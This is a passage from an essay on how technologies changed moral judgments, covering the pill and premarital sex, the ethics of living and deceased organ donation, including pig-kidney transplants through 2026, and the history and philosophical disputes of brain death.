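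Goldin and Katz look for the pill's effects more directly by comparing women born in the same year in different American states, after allowing for lasting differences between the states. States gave young unmarried women access to the pill in different years, mostly between 1968 and the early 1970s, as they lowered the age of majority or let "mature minors" consent to treatment. The early states included California, Georgia, Mississippi and Arkansas, so the strength of the women's movement probably did not determine the timing. Among college graduates, easier access was associated with a fall of about 2 percentage points in the share who married before 23. Goldin and Katz argue that the pill let women begin a long professional training without giving up sex or risking a pregnancy. Women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. Using similar comparisons, the economist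 Martha Bailey linked early access to lower fertility and more paid work.

Abortion became legal in the same years, which makes its effects hard to separate from the pill's. In Goldin and Katz's results, the pill's effect on marriage shrinks and loses statistical significance when they control for the abortion rate. The pill's effect returns when they also allow for a different trend in each state, and the effect of abortion disappears.

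Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, used statutes, court rulings and newspapers of the period to check when young women gained access to the pill. Her dates differed from Goldin and Katz's in 27 states and from Bailey's in 20, and she attributed most of the differences to errors in the earlier work. She also recorded when minors could consent to an abortion, which those studies had not done. With these corrections, she found that access to the pill had little or no effect on whether women married or gave birth young. Where abortion was legal and minors could consent to it, the share of women who gave birth before 19 was 5 percentage points lower, and the share who married before 19 was 5.5 points lower. Nearly all of the drop in marriages came from fewer women marrying while pregnant.

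Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, argues that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution and that abortion allowed women to delay marriage and motherhood. Women in the age groups that could get the pill as teenagers started having sex earlier. Each of them probably ran a lower risk of pregnancy, but so many more were having sex that the number of pregnancies hardly changed. Abortion then reduced the number of births. Her evidence for the pill's effect on sexual behaviour is weaker, because it comes from trends across generations rather than comparisons between states.

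Researchers still disagree about how the pill affected marriage. In *Marriage and Emancipation in the Age of the Pill*, Edlund and Machado find that it made early marriage more attractive, because in many states a minor who married could get the pill without asking her parents. In *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, IWPR accepts that abortion had the larger effect on teenage births but points out that a young woman who knows she will be able to control her fertility may plan a different life, even if she ends up with the same number of children.

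On sexual behaviour, Myers's reading seems the most plausible. The pill sped up a change that condoms, better information and the reformers had already begun, and its effect may have been larger than the one percentage point Greenwood and Guner estimate. But it can't have been the main cause of the whole rise, because half of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex by 1970, only a few years after single women began taking the pill in large numbers.

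### From behaviour to approval

None of these economists measured people's moral views, but Hopster and colleagues cite a study of American surveys that did. The study, by the psychologist Jean Twenge and others, found that the share of Americans who said premarital sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s.

Behaviour seems to have changed before attitudes did. Around 1970, the share of young women who had had premarital sex was much larger than the share of all adults who saw nothing wrong with it. Approval kept rising for the next forty years.

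A lower risk of pregnancy could lead more couples to have sex before marriage, but it doesn't explain why other people would stop objecting. Many people may have supported the rule against it to keep women from being left alone with a child, and seen less need for it once couples could avoid having one. Greenwood and Guner suggest that a norm can survive because people shun whoever breaks it, then collapse when too many people have a reason to break it. They also mention related work in which contraception affects how firmly parents and churches choose to teach children about chastity. All of these explanations could be true at once, and the surveys don't provide a way to distinguish them.

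The change may not have required people to value sex more than before. The economist Gary Becker, whom Greenwood and Guner quote, thought that the growth of trial marriages and other premarital contact was partly a rational response to better contraceptives, and was not "decisive evidence" that the young valued sexual experience more than their elders had. If so, the change resembles the reversal over cigarettes, where people reached a new judgment from the same values. But Hopster and colleagues also describe a decline in the importance of chastity, purity and modesty as virtues, and a growing belief that sexuality is something to celebrate, which suggests that people's values changed as well as their estimates of risk.

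People who accepted contraception within marriage could also no longer use a common argument against homosexuality, which held that sex is legitimate only if it could produce children. In *Contraception and Chastity* (1972), the Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked what objection to homosexual acts could remain if deliberately sterile intercourse was permissible. She took this as a reason to reject contraception, while many others who accepted the same inference took it as a reason to accept homosexuality. The inference did not depend on any change in the burdens of pregnancy.

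### A correct forecast and a changed verdict

The Anglican bishops of 1930 and Pope Paul VI in 1968 expected contraception to weaken the rule against sex outside marriage, and they were right about how behaviour and belief would change. But some of the reformers' hopes, such as fewer abortions, were not met. The number of abortions rose sharply after the US Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in 1973. In 1979, about 56% of pregnancies among unmarried American teenagers ended in abortion.

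To Paul VI, looser sexual norms were clearly a moral decline, and he expected his readers to agree. Many people who grew up later would call the same change a gain in freedom and honesty. Even a perfect forecast in 1968 would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides would still have disagreed about whether the predicted world was worse.

Later generations had seen the results of contraception and learned something from them, for example that people who had lived with someone before marriage could go on to be decent husbands and wives. But they also learned their standards in a society that contraception had helped to create, and Paul VI would have seen their approval as part of the decline he had predicted. Neither side can therefore use its own approval or disapproval as independent evidence of whether the change was good.

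Some of the consequences look bad by standards that both sides share. Births outside marriage rose from 3% of American births in 1920 to 33% in 1999, despite far better contraception, because participation in premarital sex grew faster than the risk of pregnancy fell. A rough calculation illustrates this. When 6% of young women run a yearly risk of 72%, about 4 in 100 can expect a pregnancy; when 75% run a risk of 28%, about 21 in 100 can. The figures are rough because few teenagers are sexually active all year.

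The economists George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz argued in 1996 that contraception and abortion had also weakened the position of women who wanted neither. Previously, such a woman could refuse to sleep with a man unless he promised to marry her if she became pregnant. Once other women would sleep with him without that promise, she had less power to insist on it. Their argument is close to Paul VI's fear that contraception would make men respect women less, but it doesn't depend on Catholic premises.

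Catholics who still defend *Humanae Vitae* point to such effects, but their case rests on the principle that separating sex from procreation is wrong, even if everybody is happy with the results. The same principle leads the Church to reject in vitro fertilization, which produces children without sex. The main difficulty is that the Church allows couples to restrict sex to infertile days, although they intend to avoid a child just as much as couples who use the pill. Anscombe answered that using the pill makes the act itself infertile, whereas waiting for infertile days does not. Someone who accepts this distinction has a consistent position that polls cannot refute, but the majority of the papal commission evidently did not find it persuasive.

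### Who carried the burden

Many feminists welcomed the pill but also criticized the burdens it placed on women. Hopster and colleagues list side effects including mood changes, nausea, high blood pressure and an increased risk of stroke, and note that the pill often left contraception entirely to the woman. The first reports of dangerous blood clots appeared in Britain in 1961, but in 1963 the Food and Drug Administration concluded that the pill had not caused them. When Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings on the risks in 1970, women in the audience interrupted to ask why he had not called any pill users to testify. That year the agency began requiring a leaflet about the health risks in every package.

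Other feminists doubted that the new sexual norms had freed women at all. Andrea Dworkin argued in 1983 that the sexual revolution had mainly made women more available to men. She shared almost none of Paul VI's beliefs about sex, but her complaint overlaps with his second prediction.

His third prediction, about governments, also had some truth in it. India sterilized millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure, and China began enforcing its one-child policy a few years later. There was coercion in the United States as well. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* argues that Americans did not all move from valuing chastity to valuing sexual freedom. Many evangelicals never did. Black Americans had only recently, and precariously, gained control over their own reproduction after slavery, and forced sterilization and the pill were among the technologies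 that helped stigmatize Black women for having children. These women had good reason to value the freedom to have children as well as the freedom to avoid having them.

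## Organ transplantation and the ethics of taking and giving organs

A living kidney donor has a major operation that brings them no physical benefit, whereas a woman who takes chloroform or the pill runs a risk for her own benefit. The surgeon injures a healthy person to help someone else. Transplants from living donors could not become routine until doctors, theologians and judges had decided whether this was permissible.

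### The healthy twin

In 1954, 23-year-old Richard Herrick arrived at the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston, dying of kidney failure. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Doctor Who Made Kidney Transplants Possible* recounts that he had a healthy identical twin, Ronald. The body normally rejects tissue from another person, but doctors knew that skin grafts between identical twins lasted, so a kidney probably would too. The surgeon Joseph Murray had already developed the operation in dogs.

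In his Nobel lecture, *The First Successful Organ Transplants in Man*, Murray (1990) recalled that the only remaining problem was an ethical one. He said the operation was the first time in medical history that a healthy person had undergone major surgery for someone else's benefit. However, a mother in Paris had already given her son a kidney in December 1952, and he died within weeks. Murray's team had still never asked a healthy person to do this, and they consulted other doctors, lawyers and clergy of all denominations before offering the operation.

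Ronald asked whether the hospital would look after his health for the rest of his life if he went ahead with the operation. His surgeon said of course it would not, then asked whether Ronald thought anyone in the room would ever refuse to help him. Ronald agreed to the operation, and Richard lived another eight years.

### A part for the sake of the whole

Catholic moralists judged surgery by the principle of totality. It holds that the parts of a body exist for the good of the whole, so a person may sacrifice a part when the whole needs it. Thomas Aquinas used the principle to justify removing a diseased limb. Pope Pius XII told urologists in 1953 that it also covered healthy organs. For example, a surgeon could castrate a man with prostate cancer if the normal working of his testicles made the cancer worse.

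The principle of totality could not justify taking Ronald's kidney. In *Pope Pius XII and the Principle of Totality*, the American Jesuit Gerald Kelly (1955) explained that Pius insisted the principle applies to a physical body and not to a society. A citizen does not exist for the sake of the state in the way a hand exists for the sake of the body, so the state may not sacrifice one person to benefit others. Pius had totalitarian governments and abusive medical experiments in mind. But if Ronald was not a part of Richard, or of a larger body that included both, there was no whole for whose good he could give up a kidney. Pius had also said that an organ has no purpose outside the body it belongs to.

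Theologians who favoured donation appealed to charity instead. A priest named Cunningham had defended transplants in a dissertation in 1944, ten years before the Herrick operation. His side argued that one's neighbour is "another self", so people may do for a neighbour what they may do for themselves in similar circumstances. The benefit had to be in proportion to the harm, and the donor could not run a great risk of death or completely lose an important function. The Catholic Education Resource Center's *Organ Donations* explains that a person can stay healthy with one kidney and may give the other, but may not give an eye to a blind person, because that would impair the donor's sight.

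Opponents replied that a man who dies saving a friend doesn't intend his own death, whereas a donor's surgeon does intend to remove the kidney. They thought that deliberately removing a healthy organ was wrong in itself unless it benefited the person it was taken from, and that a charitable motive couldn't change this. Kelly (1956), in *The Morality of Mutilation*, answered that they were assuming the point in dispute. He also borrowed an example from another Jesuit, John Connery. Every moralist would let a surgeon perform a caesarean section purely for the baby's sake, and that is a deliberate injury to one person for the good of another. Kelly had seen no answer to this example, and I think the best argument on either side would have to explain it.

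Kelly's argument about blood is more relevant to technology. Pius had praised blood donors in 1948, although a person's blood exists to serve that person's own body. Nobody knew that it could serve another body until medicine made transfusion possible. Kelly asked why medicine might not discover further purposes for other organs. But this reasoning could justify almost anything, since any new use for a part of the body might count as a newly discovered purpose. Kelly rejected contraception and would not have accepted a similar argument for the pill.

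He rated the case for donating one of a pair of organs "solidly probable", which meant that Catholics could act on it while theologians still disagreed. Pius could have settled the question in a speech on cornea transplants in May 1956, but he said he would not discuss living donors that day. By 1964, most theologians were debating how to justify such donations rather than whether to allow them, according to *Moral and Ethical Reflections on Human Organ Transplantation* (Murray, 1964).

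The Catholic Church has long accepted organ donation, but Catholic thinkers have never fully agreed on how to justify it. *The over-Extended Principle of Totality and Some Underlying Issues* (Gaffney, 1976) describes a growing number of Catholic writers who stretched the principle of totality to cover donation, and the Protestant Paul Ramsey's objections to this. Pope John Paul II called organ donation praiseworthy but also listed mutilation among intrinsically evil acts, and a priest interviewed by the Catholic Review has proposed a new definition of mutilation that would exclude donation.

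### Donors too young to consent

Some of the next twins were minors, and it was unclear whether parents could consent to an operation that would harm a healthy child. *Hart v. Brown*, a 1972 Connecticut decision, lists three Massachusetts rulings from June to November 1957 that let parents consent for donors aged 19, 14 and 14.

The Massachusetts judges reasoned that donating would benefit the donors, because a twin's death would seriously harm them emotionally. Murray also worried about this harm to a healthy twin whom the law prevented from saving his brother. In 1969 a Kentucky court went further and approved taking a kidney from a 27-year-old man with a mental age of six to give to the brother he depended on emotionally.

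These courts kept the rule that surgery must benefit the patient by counting the donor's grief as an injury that surgery could prevent. The theologians had admitted more candidly that the donor's body gained nothing. The courts' reasoning is also easier to abuse, since nearly every child would be better off if a sick sibling survived, and a young child cannot easily refuse.

### Barnard's operation and the anatomical gift

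Few patients have an identical twin, but drugs that suppress the immune system allowed surgeons to use other donors. In April 1962, Murray's team transplanted a kidney from an unrelated dead donor, and it worked for more than a year. By 1965, about 80% of kidneys from living relatives and 65% of those from dead donors survived for a year.

On 3 December 1967, the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted the heart of Denise Darvall, a young woman fatally injured in a road accident, into Louis Washkansky. Newspapers around the world celebrated, and Barnard became famous within days. Washkansky died of pneumonia after 18 days. Other surgeons, many of whom knew little immunology, rushed to repeat the operation. Murray, exaggerating a little, said that their patients all died of rejection within a few months, and called 1968 to 1970 "transplantation's darkest hour". Barnard's second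 patient lived for 19 months, but the results were bad enough that most hospitals stopped. Critics asked whether surgeons were experimenting on desperate people, and whether the donors were really dead.

American law was also unclear about who could donate a dead person's organs. Kelly had noted in 1955 that if a dying man left his corneas to an eye bank and his relatives objected after his death, the relatives usually prevailed in law. The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act of 1968, a model law for the states to adopt, let adults donate their organs by signing a document and gave their decision priority over their relatives' wishes. If the dead person had left no instructions, relatives could make the gift. Every state soon adopted some version of the act, although hospitals generally kept asking families.

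When people call the removal of an organ a gift rather than a mutilation, they treat it as an act that deserves thanks instead of an injury that needs an excuse. The surgery is the same under either description, which makes this a good example of what Hopster calls conceptual mediation. Cunningham's argument from charity already contained the idea of giving, and the model law made it the ordinary legal description. USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* now calls donation after death "noble" and allows living donation if the risks to the donor are proportionate to the good sought for the recipient.

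### Giving a kidney to a stranger

Doctors took longer to accept living donors who had no tie to the patient. In the 1960s and 1970s, many suspected that anyone who offered a kidney to a stranger was mentally ill, and most hospitals turned such people away. In 1964, Murray thought that using living unrelated volunteers was especially hard to justify. He compared surgeons who took organs from healthy people, without looking for a better source, to lumber barons felling trees indiscriminately.

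Some of this caution made sense at the time. A kidney from an unrelated donor was likely to fail, so the donor would probably suffer for nothing. As the drugs improved, donating to a stranger became a reasonable way to save a life, and the offer was harder to treat as a symptom. Hospitals still assess these donors psychologically, but they no longer assume that such generosity is a sign of illness. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) reports that altruistic donations made up 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–20 and 7% in the United States in 2021.

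### Buying and selling kidneys

The 1968 model law did not forbid payment. In 1983 a Virginia doctor proposed to broker kidneys from living sellers, including poor people abroad, and the next year Congress made it a crime to buy or sell organs for transplant. In 1988 Iran instead set up a regulated system in which the government pays living donors and the recipient usually pays them as well.

Supporters of payment point to the people who die waiting. About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, according to HealthDay's *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (2026), and surgeons performed fewer than 26,000 kidney transplants last year. They also ask why the donor should be the only one involved who goes unpaid, when societies let people take dangerous jobs for money. Opponents answer that the sellers are mostly poor and often in debt, as they are in Iran, so a market moves kidneys from poor people to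 those who can pay. Murray had already quoted the geneticist Joshua Lederberg's warning about "a market in human flesh" in 1964.

Americans and Iranians could perform the same operation, and both wanted to save patients. They disagreed about whether payment corrupts the exchange, and thinking of donation as a gift affects how people answer that question. Someone who thinks donation is permissible because it is charitable will probably see a sale as a different act, but a father might sell his kidney to pay for his daughter's medical treatment, which is surely charitable too.

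### Does presuming consent produce more organs?

Under an opt-in system, people become donors after death only if they or their families agree. Under an opt-out system, the law presumes they agree unless they have objected. The Catechism requires explicit consent from the donor or a proxy, and it is hard to call something a gift if the giver never decided to give it. Supporters of opt-out think most people are willing to donate but never get round to registering.

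Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time, and concluded that donation and transplant rates are higher under opt-out (presumed consent) laws, though these laws are one factor among many. However, the Max Planck Society's *Organ donation* describes a study of Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales that found no increase in deceased donation after they switched to opt-out.

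A simple before-and-after comparison of consent rates in Wales can mislead about the effect of its opt-out law. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation* reports that 61% of potential donor cases ended in consent in the law's first 18 months, up from a low of 45.8% in 2014/15. But consent also rose significantly in the rest of the United Kingdom, which had not changed its law.

Güntürkün and colleagues compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 that kept opt-in systems. Switching was followed by 1.21 more deceased donors per million people a year, an increase too small to distinguish from chance, and by 4.59 fewer living donors, a drop of 29%. A deceased donor provides about 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys, so these estimates imply a net loss of roughly 2.5 kidneys per million people a year. The researchers' surveys and experiments suggest that people become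 less willing to give to friends and strangers because they think the new law has solved the shortage. But this can't explain the whole drop if altruistic donors make up only 7% to 10% of living kidney donors. Even if they all stopped, the total would fall by at most 10%. Three of the six countries switched during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the size of the drop is quite uncertain.

*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figures for England and the Netherlands, which both switched to opt-out consent in 2020. In England, the share of families who agreed to donation when asked fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. According to a government-commissioned evaluation, the law was unlikely to have caused the fall in consent.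 Public confidence in the National Health Service fell sharply over the same period, which may have contributed.

The Dutch government entered every adult in a new donor register. By January 2026, 34% had agreed to donate, 31% had refused, 11% had left the decision to relatives or another person, and the 24% who had not replied were recorded as having "no objection". The number of Dutch donors rose to 360 in 2024, but this was partly because of better techniques for preserving organs and more donations after euthanasia. The overall consent rate stayed at about 35%, because many people used the register to refuse.

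In both countries, families turn down donation in more than half of the cases that rest on presumed consent, so they evidently don't regard silence as a decision. Spain has a similar law to England's but, according to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022. England's 2025 total works out to about 21 per million. Hospital organization and public trust seem to matter more than the legal default.

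### Pig kidneys in late 2026

Transplants from animals could avoid these disputes about human donors. In March 2024, surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Pig kidney kept man off dialysis for 9 months* reports that he died of heart disease on day 52 and that the autopsy showed no sign of rejection, although doctors had treated him for an earlier episode of it.

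Tim Andrews received a pig kidney at the same hospital in January 2025. It kept him off dialysis for 271 days, a record at the time. Daily Tribune's *Pig Kidney Bridge to Human Transplant Marks Medical First* (2026) explains that doctors reduced his immunosuppressive drugs after about six months because of an infection, and the organ later failed. He received a human kidney in January 2026, and the pig kidney did not seem to have made his body more likely to reject the human one. On 22 November 2026, Molly Falco became the first person known to have lived for a year with a pig kidney. She still tires easily and wears a mask in public to avoid infections. A trial with 33 patients is due to start in January, and eGenesis, which supplies the kidneys, hopes for approval by the end of 2029, according to International Business Times' *Genetically Engineered Pig Kidneys Show Success In Human Transplant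 Trials*.

Using a pig kidney does not require injuring a healthy person, so the objection that troubled Murray and the theologians no longer applies. The Hastings Center's *Ethics and Organ Transplantation* lists three remaining concerns: the spread of animal diseases, the exploitation of research participants, and the welfare of the animals.

Doctors found no pig viruses or other pig pathogens in Andrews. This is reassuring, but one case is little evidence about the risk of a rare infection that could spread to people who never consented. Andrews had an estimated 9% chance of getting a human kidney within five years and a greater than 40% chance of dying or leaving the waiting list. Those odds gave him a good reason to volunteer, and would also make it hard for someone in his position to refuse.

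The welfare objection has less force against people who eat pork, since saving a life is a much better reason to kill a pig than wanting to eat it, but it keeps its full force for people who oppose killing pigs for either purpose. Adam Negri, a Canadian bioethicist quoted by HealthDay, welcomed Falco's milestone but pointed out that signing up more human donors, including living ones, would probably be far cheaper.

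## Brain death and the legal definition of death

A living donor can give up a kidney but not a heart, so surgeons who transplant hearts need donors who have died. They also need a heart in good condition, and a heart deteriorates quickly once blood stops flowing through it. The ideal donor would be a dead person whose heart was still beating, which hardly anyone before the 1950s would have thought possible.

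### Beyond coma

The heart and lungs supply the brain with oxygen, and the brain stem drives breathing. If either system fails, the other normally fails within minutes. But a heart can keep beating without signals from the brain as long as it gets oxygen. By the mid-1950s, doctors had machines that filled the lungs with air (Undark, 2021), which let them keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working.

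In 1959 the French doctors Mollaret and Goulon described comatose patients who did not breathe for themselves and had no brain-stem reflexes or electrical activity in the brain, according to the clinical overview *Brain death*. They called the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, which left open whether the patients were alive.

On 24 November 1957, Pope Pius XII answered three questions from Bruno Haid, an anesthesiologist at the surgical clinic in Innsbruck (*Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica*, 1957). Haid asked whether doctors had to use a respirator in hopeless cases, whether they could remove it when the patient's circulation would then stop within minutes, and whether such a patient was already dead.

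Pius held that people normally have a duty to use only ordinary means of preserving life, meaning those that impose no extraordinary burden on themselves or others. A respirator in a hopeless case went beyond this. The family could therefore ask the doctor to stop, and the doctor could agree, without committing euthanasia. (If the patient had not received the last rites, the doctor had to keep the respirator running until a priest could give them.)

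He left the question of death to doctors, because no religious principle could settle it in a particular case. But he saw general reasons to believe that human life continues as long as its vital functions do, even with artificial help, and he distinguished these functions from the mere life of the organs. He said that if doctors could not resolve a doubt, they should generally presume that the patient was alive. On his view, a doctor could switch off the respirator without first deciding whether the patient was dead.

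### The Harvard committee

In December 1967 Barnard waited for his donor's heart to stop before removing it, a delay that can damage the heart. In August 1968 a Harvard committee chaired by Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist, proposed a definition of death under which surgeons would not have to wait for the heart to stop. The committee's 13 members included Joseph Murray, who had transplanted Ronald Herrick's kidney, as well as a lawyer, a theologian and a historian of science.

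Beecher, Adams, Barger and colleagues (1968), in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, gave two reasons for redefining death. Patients with no hope of recovering consciousness were a great burden on their families and on hospitals, and they occupied beds that other patients needed. Obsolete criteria for death could also cause controversy when surgeons tried to obtain organs. The committee proposed four tests:

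1. The patient does not respond to anything, even intense pain.
2. The patient makes no movements and does not breathe. Doctors watch for at least an hour, and switch off the respirator for three minutes to see whether the patient tries to take a breath.
3. The patient has no reflexes. For example, the pupils stay wide in bright light, and the eyes do not move when a doctor puts ice water in the ears.
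4. An electroencephalogram, which records the brain's electrical activity, is flat. The committee treated this test as confirmation and did not insist on it where no machine was available.

Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out a very low body temperature and drugs such as barbiturates, because either can make a working brain look dead.

The committee told doctors to declare the patient dead first and turn off the respirator afterwards. Otherwise, it warned, they would be turning it off on someone who was still legally alive. It cited an Arkansas case in which Hugh and Lucy Smith were in a car accident in April 1957. Hugh died at the scene, and Lucy died after 17 days in a coma. A petitioner argued that they had died together, because both had lost the power to will at the same instant. The state's Supreme Court dismissed the argument in 1958,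 stating that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

The committee nevertheless thought no new statute was necessary, because courts treated death as a question of fact and relied on doctors to answer it. If doctors agreed on new criteria, courts could adopt them. The committee recommended that doctors inform the family rather than make them decide, and that the doctors who declared death take no part in a later transplant.

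The committee cited Pius XII in support, including his statement that the Church was not competent to determine the moment of death. It left out his remark that life may continue under artificial support.

The contrast between Pius and the committee helps explain why *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* uses brain death as an example. A doctor could stop treating a patient on a ventilator who was alive but beyond help, but could not cut out the heart. If the patient was dead, the doctor could do both without anyone having to give up the rule against killing. The concept of death determined what doctors could do, since the machine was the same in either case.

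### How much the need for organs mattered

Historians disagree about how far the demand for organs drove the committee. Mita Giacomini, who studied its files for *A change of heart and a change of mind?* (1997), found that researchers had argued about the features of the syndrome throughout the 1960s, so ventilators and electroencephalographs did not determine the definition on their own. She argues that transplant interests had a particularly strong influence on the final criteria, perhaps more because of the need for kidneys than for hearts. Peter Singer and Charles Camosy, in Project Syndicate (2023), also point to archival evidence that the committee explicitly discussed changing the definition to obtain more organs.

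Gary Belkin, a psychiatrist and historian, gives more weight to doctors' attempts to understand coma and decide when treatment should end. De Georgia's *History of brain death as death* likewise treats transplantation as one of several parallel developments.

In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog recounts that Beecher approached the medical school's dean early in 1968, which would make the committee look like a response to Barnard. But Robert Veatch, who was Beecher's student, remembers in *Would a Reasonable Person Now Accept the 1968 Harvard Brain Death Report?* (2018) that the committee began meeting in 1967. Beecher had written to the dean in October 1967, before anyone had transplanted a human heart. However, his letter already mentioned patients waiting for donors, which fits Giacomini's suggestion about kidneys.

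Both motives were probably real. Relieving hospitals of hopeless patients did not require a new definition of death, because Pius had offered another solution. In practice, though, Clinton (2025) points out in *Defining Death Anew* that American doctors had no generally accepted way to take a living patient off a respirator until the *Quinlan* decision of 1976. Declaring the patient dead solved that problem too. But doctors needed a new definition to justify taking a beating heart without allowing surgeons to kill.

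### Writing the definition into law

American courts soon had to consider the new definition. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain hemorrhage after a fall. He had been in the hospital for about twenty hours. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead because his brain had stopped functioning.

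Kansas passed the first law recognizing brain death in 1970, at the request of a transplant program. Beecher opposed such laws because he thought they would hold back medicine. Alexander Capron and Leon Kass supported legislation but criticized the Kansas law for mentioning transplants, which suggested that a patient might be dead for the purposes of donation and alive otherwise. They also objected that the law seemed to describe two kinds of death.

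Other states copied Kansas or wrote their own versions, so a patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in the next. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1980, was meant to end this. Under the act, a person is dead if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. A presidential commission, with Capron as its executive director, explained and endorsed the act in 1981. According to Clinton, 37 states now have the act, and the others also recognize brain death.

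The act matters to transplant surgeons because of the dead donor rule, which allows them to take vital organs only from people who are already dead. According to *Neonatal and Pediatric Organ Donation*, the rule is based on the principle that removing the organs must not kill the donor. Someone who meets either of the act's criteria for death can donate without the surgeon breaking the rule.

The act does not explain why these two conditions both count as death, which is the hardest question. The commission deliberately left out an explanation because it feared that taking a philosophical position would reduce support for the act, and this approach worked well politically.

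### Is a brain-dead body dead?

Veatch thought that a person dies when consciousness is permanently lost, even if the body still breathes unaided. The philosopher Richard Roelofs replied that a frog plainly survives the loss of its brain tissue, and he saw no reason to treat humans differently. The philosopher Elizabeth Linehan argued that nobody could be sure that a partly working brain had no consciousness, and that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than the reverse. The commission rejected Veatch's view as too great a departure from tradition and too hard to test.

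The neurologist James Bernat and his colleagues Charles Culver and Bernard Gert developed the main defence of brain death as the death of the organism. They argued that an organism dies when its parts stop working together as a whole, even if some of those parts are still alive. They thought the brain coordinates the parts, so they concluded that all death is brain death. In their view, a stopped heart is a sign of death only because the brain soon fails without blood. A patient's heart can keep beating on a ventilator after the brain has died, so doctors have to test the brain directly.

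If this were right, a body whose brain had died should soon stop functioning, whatever doctors did. Alan Shewmon, a neurologist who had once accepted brain death as death, came to think that this was not inevitable. Shewmon (1997) argued that brain-dead patients whose other organs are intact "are not yet dead" but fatally injured and in a deep coma. The next year he published a survey of about 175 patients who had survived for at least a week after the diagnosis, including one who had survived for more than 14 years.

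Advisory Board (2022) notes that brain-dead bodies can go through puberty or carry a pregnancy. The Hastings Center published an essay about a woman who gave birth to a healthy child after more than seven months of intensive care.

Nobody knows how many brain-dead patients could survive for this long, because doctors usually switch off the ventilator or remove the organs within days. Parts of the brain may also have still been working in some of Shewmon's patients. But Bernat's argument depends on the brain being necessary for integration, and a few correctly diagnosed survivors are enough to refute that. A defender can answer that the intensive-care unit integrates the body instead, but a ventilator only moves air in and out, and many patients who are obviously alive depend on one. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, also concludes that the original scientific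 rationale was wrong and that biological life can go on for years after the diagnosis.

Truog largely accepts this biology but does not want transplants to stop. He and his colleagues compare brain death to legal blindness. Someone who is legally blind may still see a little, but the law has good reasons to treat them as blind. In the same way, calling brain-dead donors dead is a useful fiction that lets surgeons save lives while appearing to respect the dead donor rule. In his view, the donation is really acceptable because the donor or family agreed to it and the donor has no prospect of recovery and can no longer suffer.

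This is more honest about the biology than Bernat's defence, but people may trust the system less if doctors tell them that a donor is legally dead but biologically alive. It also leaves open which patients should count as dead. If the law can treat some living patients as dead because they will never wake up and other people need their organs, something other than biology has to determine which patients those are.

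### Japan

In August 1968, the month the Harvard committee published its report, the surgeon Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant, in Sapporo. His donor was a student who had drowned, and the recipient, an 18-year-old, lived for 83 days. Critics questioned whether the student had been dead and whether the recipient had needed a new heart, and they accused Wada of murder. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case, but no Japanese surgeon transplanted another heart until 1999.

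The Japanese parliament allowed transplants from brain-dead donors in 1997. Under its law, doctors could declare someone dead by brain criteria only if that person had agreed in writing both to donate organs and to accept the diagnosis, and the family did not object. Of two patients with identical injuries, one could be legally dead and the other alive because only one had signed. Capron and Kass had criticized the Kansas law for implying such a difference between donors and other patients, which the Japanese law made explicit.

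Few people signed, and Japan had fewer than 100 brain-dead donors by the middle of 2010. A 2009 revision of the law, which took effect in July 2010, let families consent if the patient had left no instructions and opened donation to children under 15. Donations rose, but Japan still has far fewer deceased donors per person than the United States.

Lock (1997), in *Culture, Technology and the New Death*, compares the Japanese dispute with the much quieter acceptance of brain death in North America and links the Japanese debate to cultural ideas about the self and other people. Distrust of doctors after Wada's operation is a simpler explanation but probably not a sufficient one, because Americans had their own scandal in the Tucker case and most states adopted brain death anyway. A lack of technology does not explain the difference either, since Japan had ventilators, electroencephalographs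 and capable surgeons.

### Jahi McMath

Some Americans also refuse to accept brain death. In December 2013, doctors in Oakland, California, declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain dead after she bled heavily following throat surgery. Her heart was beating and her skin was warm, and her family did not believe she had died. Project Syndicate describes how their refusal frustrated David Durand, a doctor at the hospital.

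The family moved her to New Jersey, where the law does not allow doctors to declare brain death if it would violate the patient's religious beliefs. She went through puberty there. She died in June 2018, at 17, so she has a California death certificate from 2013 and a New Jersey one from 2018.

Shewmon watched videos of her and concluded that she sometimes moved in response to her mother's requests. If he was right, she was no longer brain dead, which casts doubt on the tests. If the movements were only reflexes, her body grew and matured for years without a working brain, which casts doubt on Bernat's theory. Nobody repeated the full set of tests, so it is hard to know which is true.

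Like the Japanese law, New Jersey's exemption lets personal conviction affect whether someone is legally dead. But Japanese patients had to opt in to the brain-death standard, while in New Jersey the standard applies unless the patient has a religious objection.

### A revision that stalled

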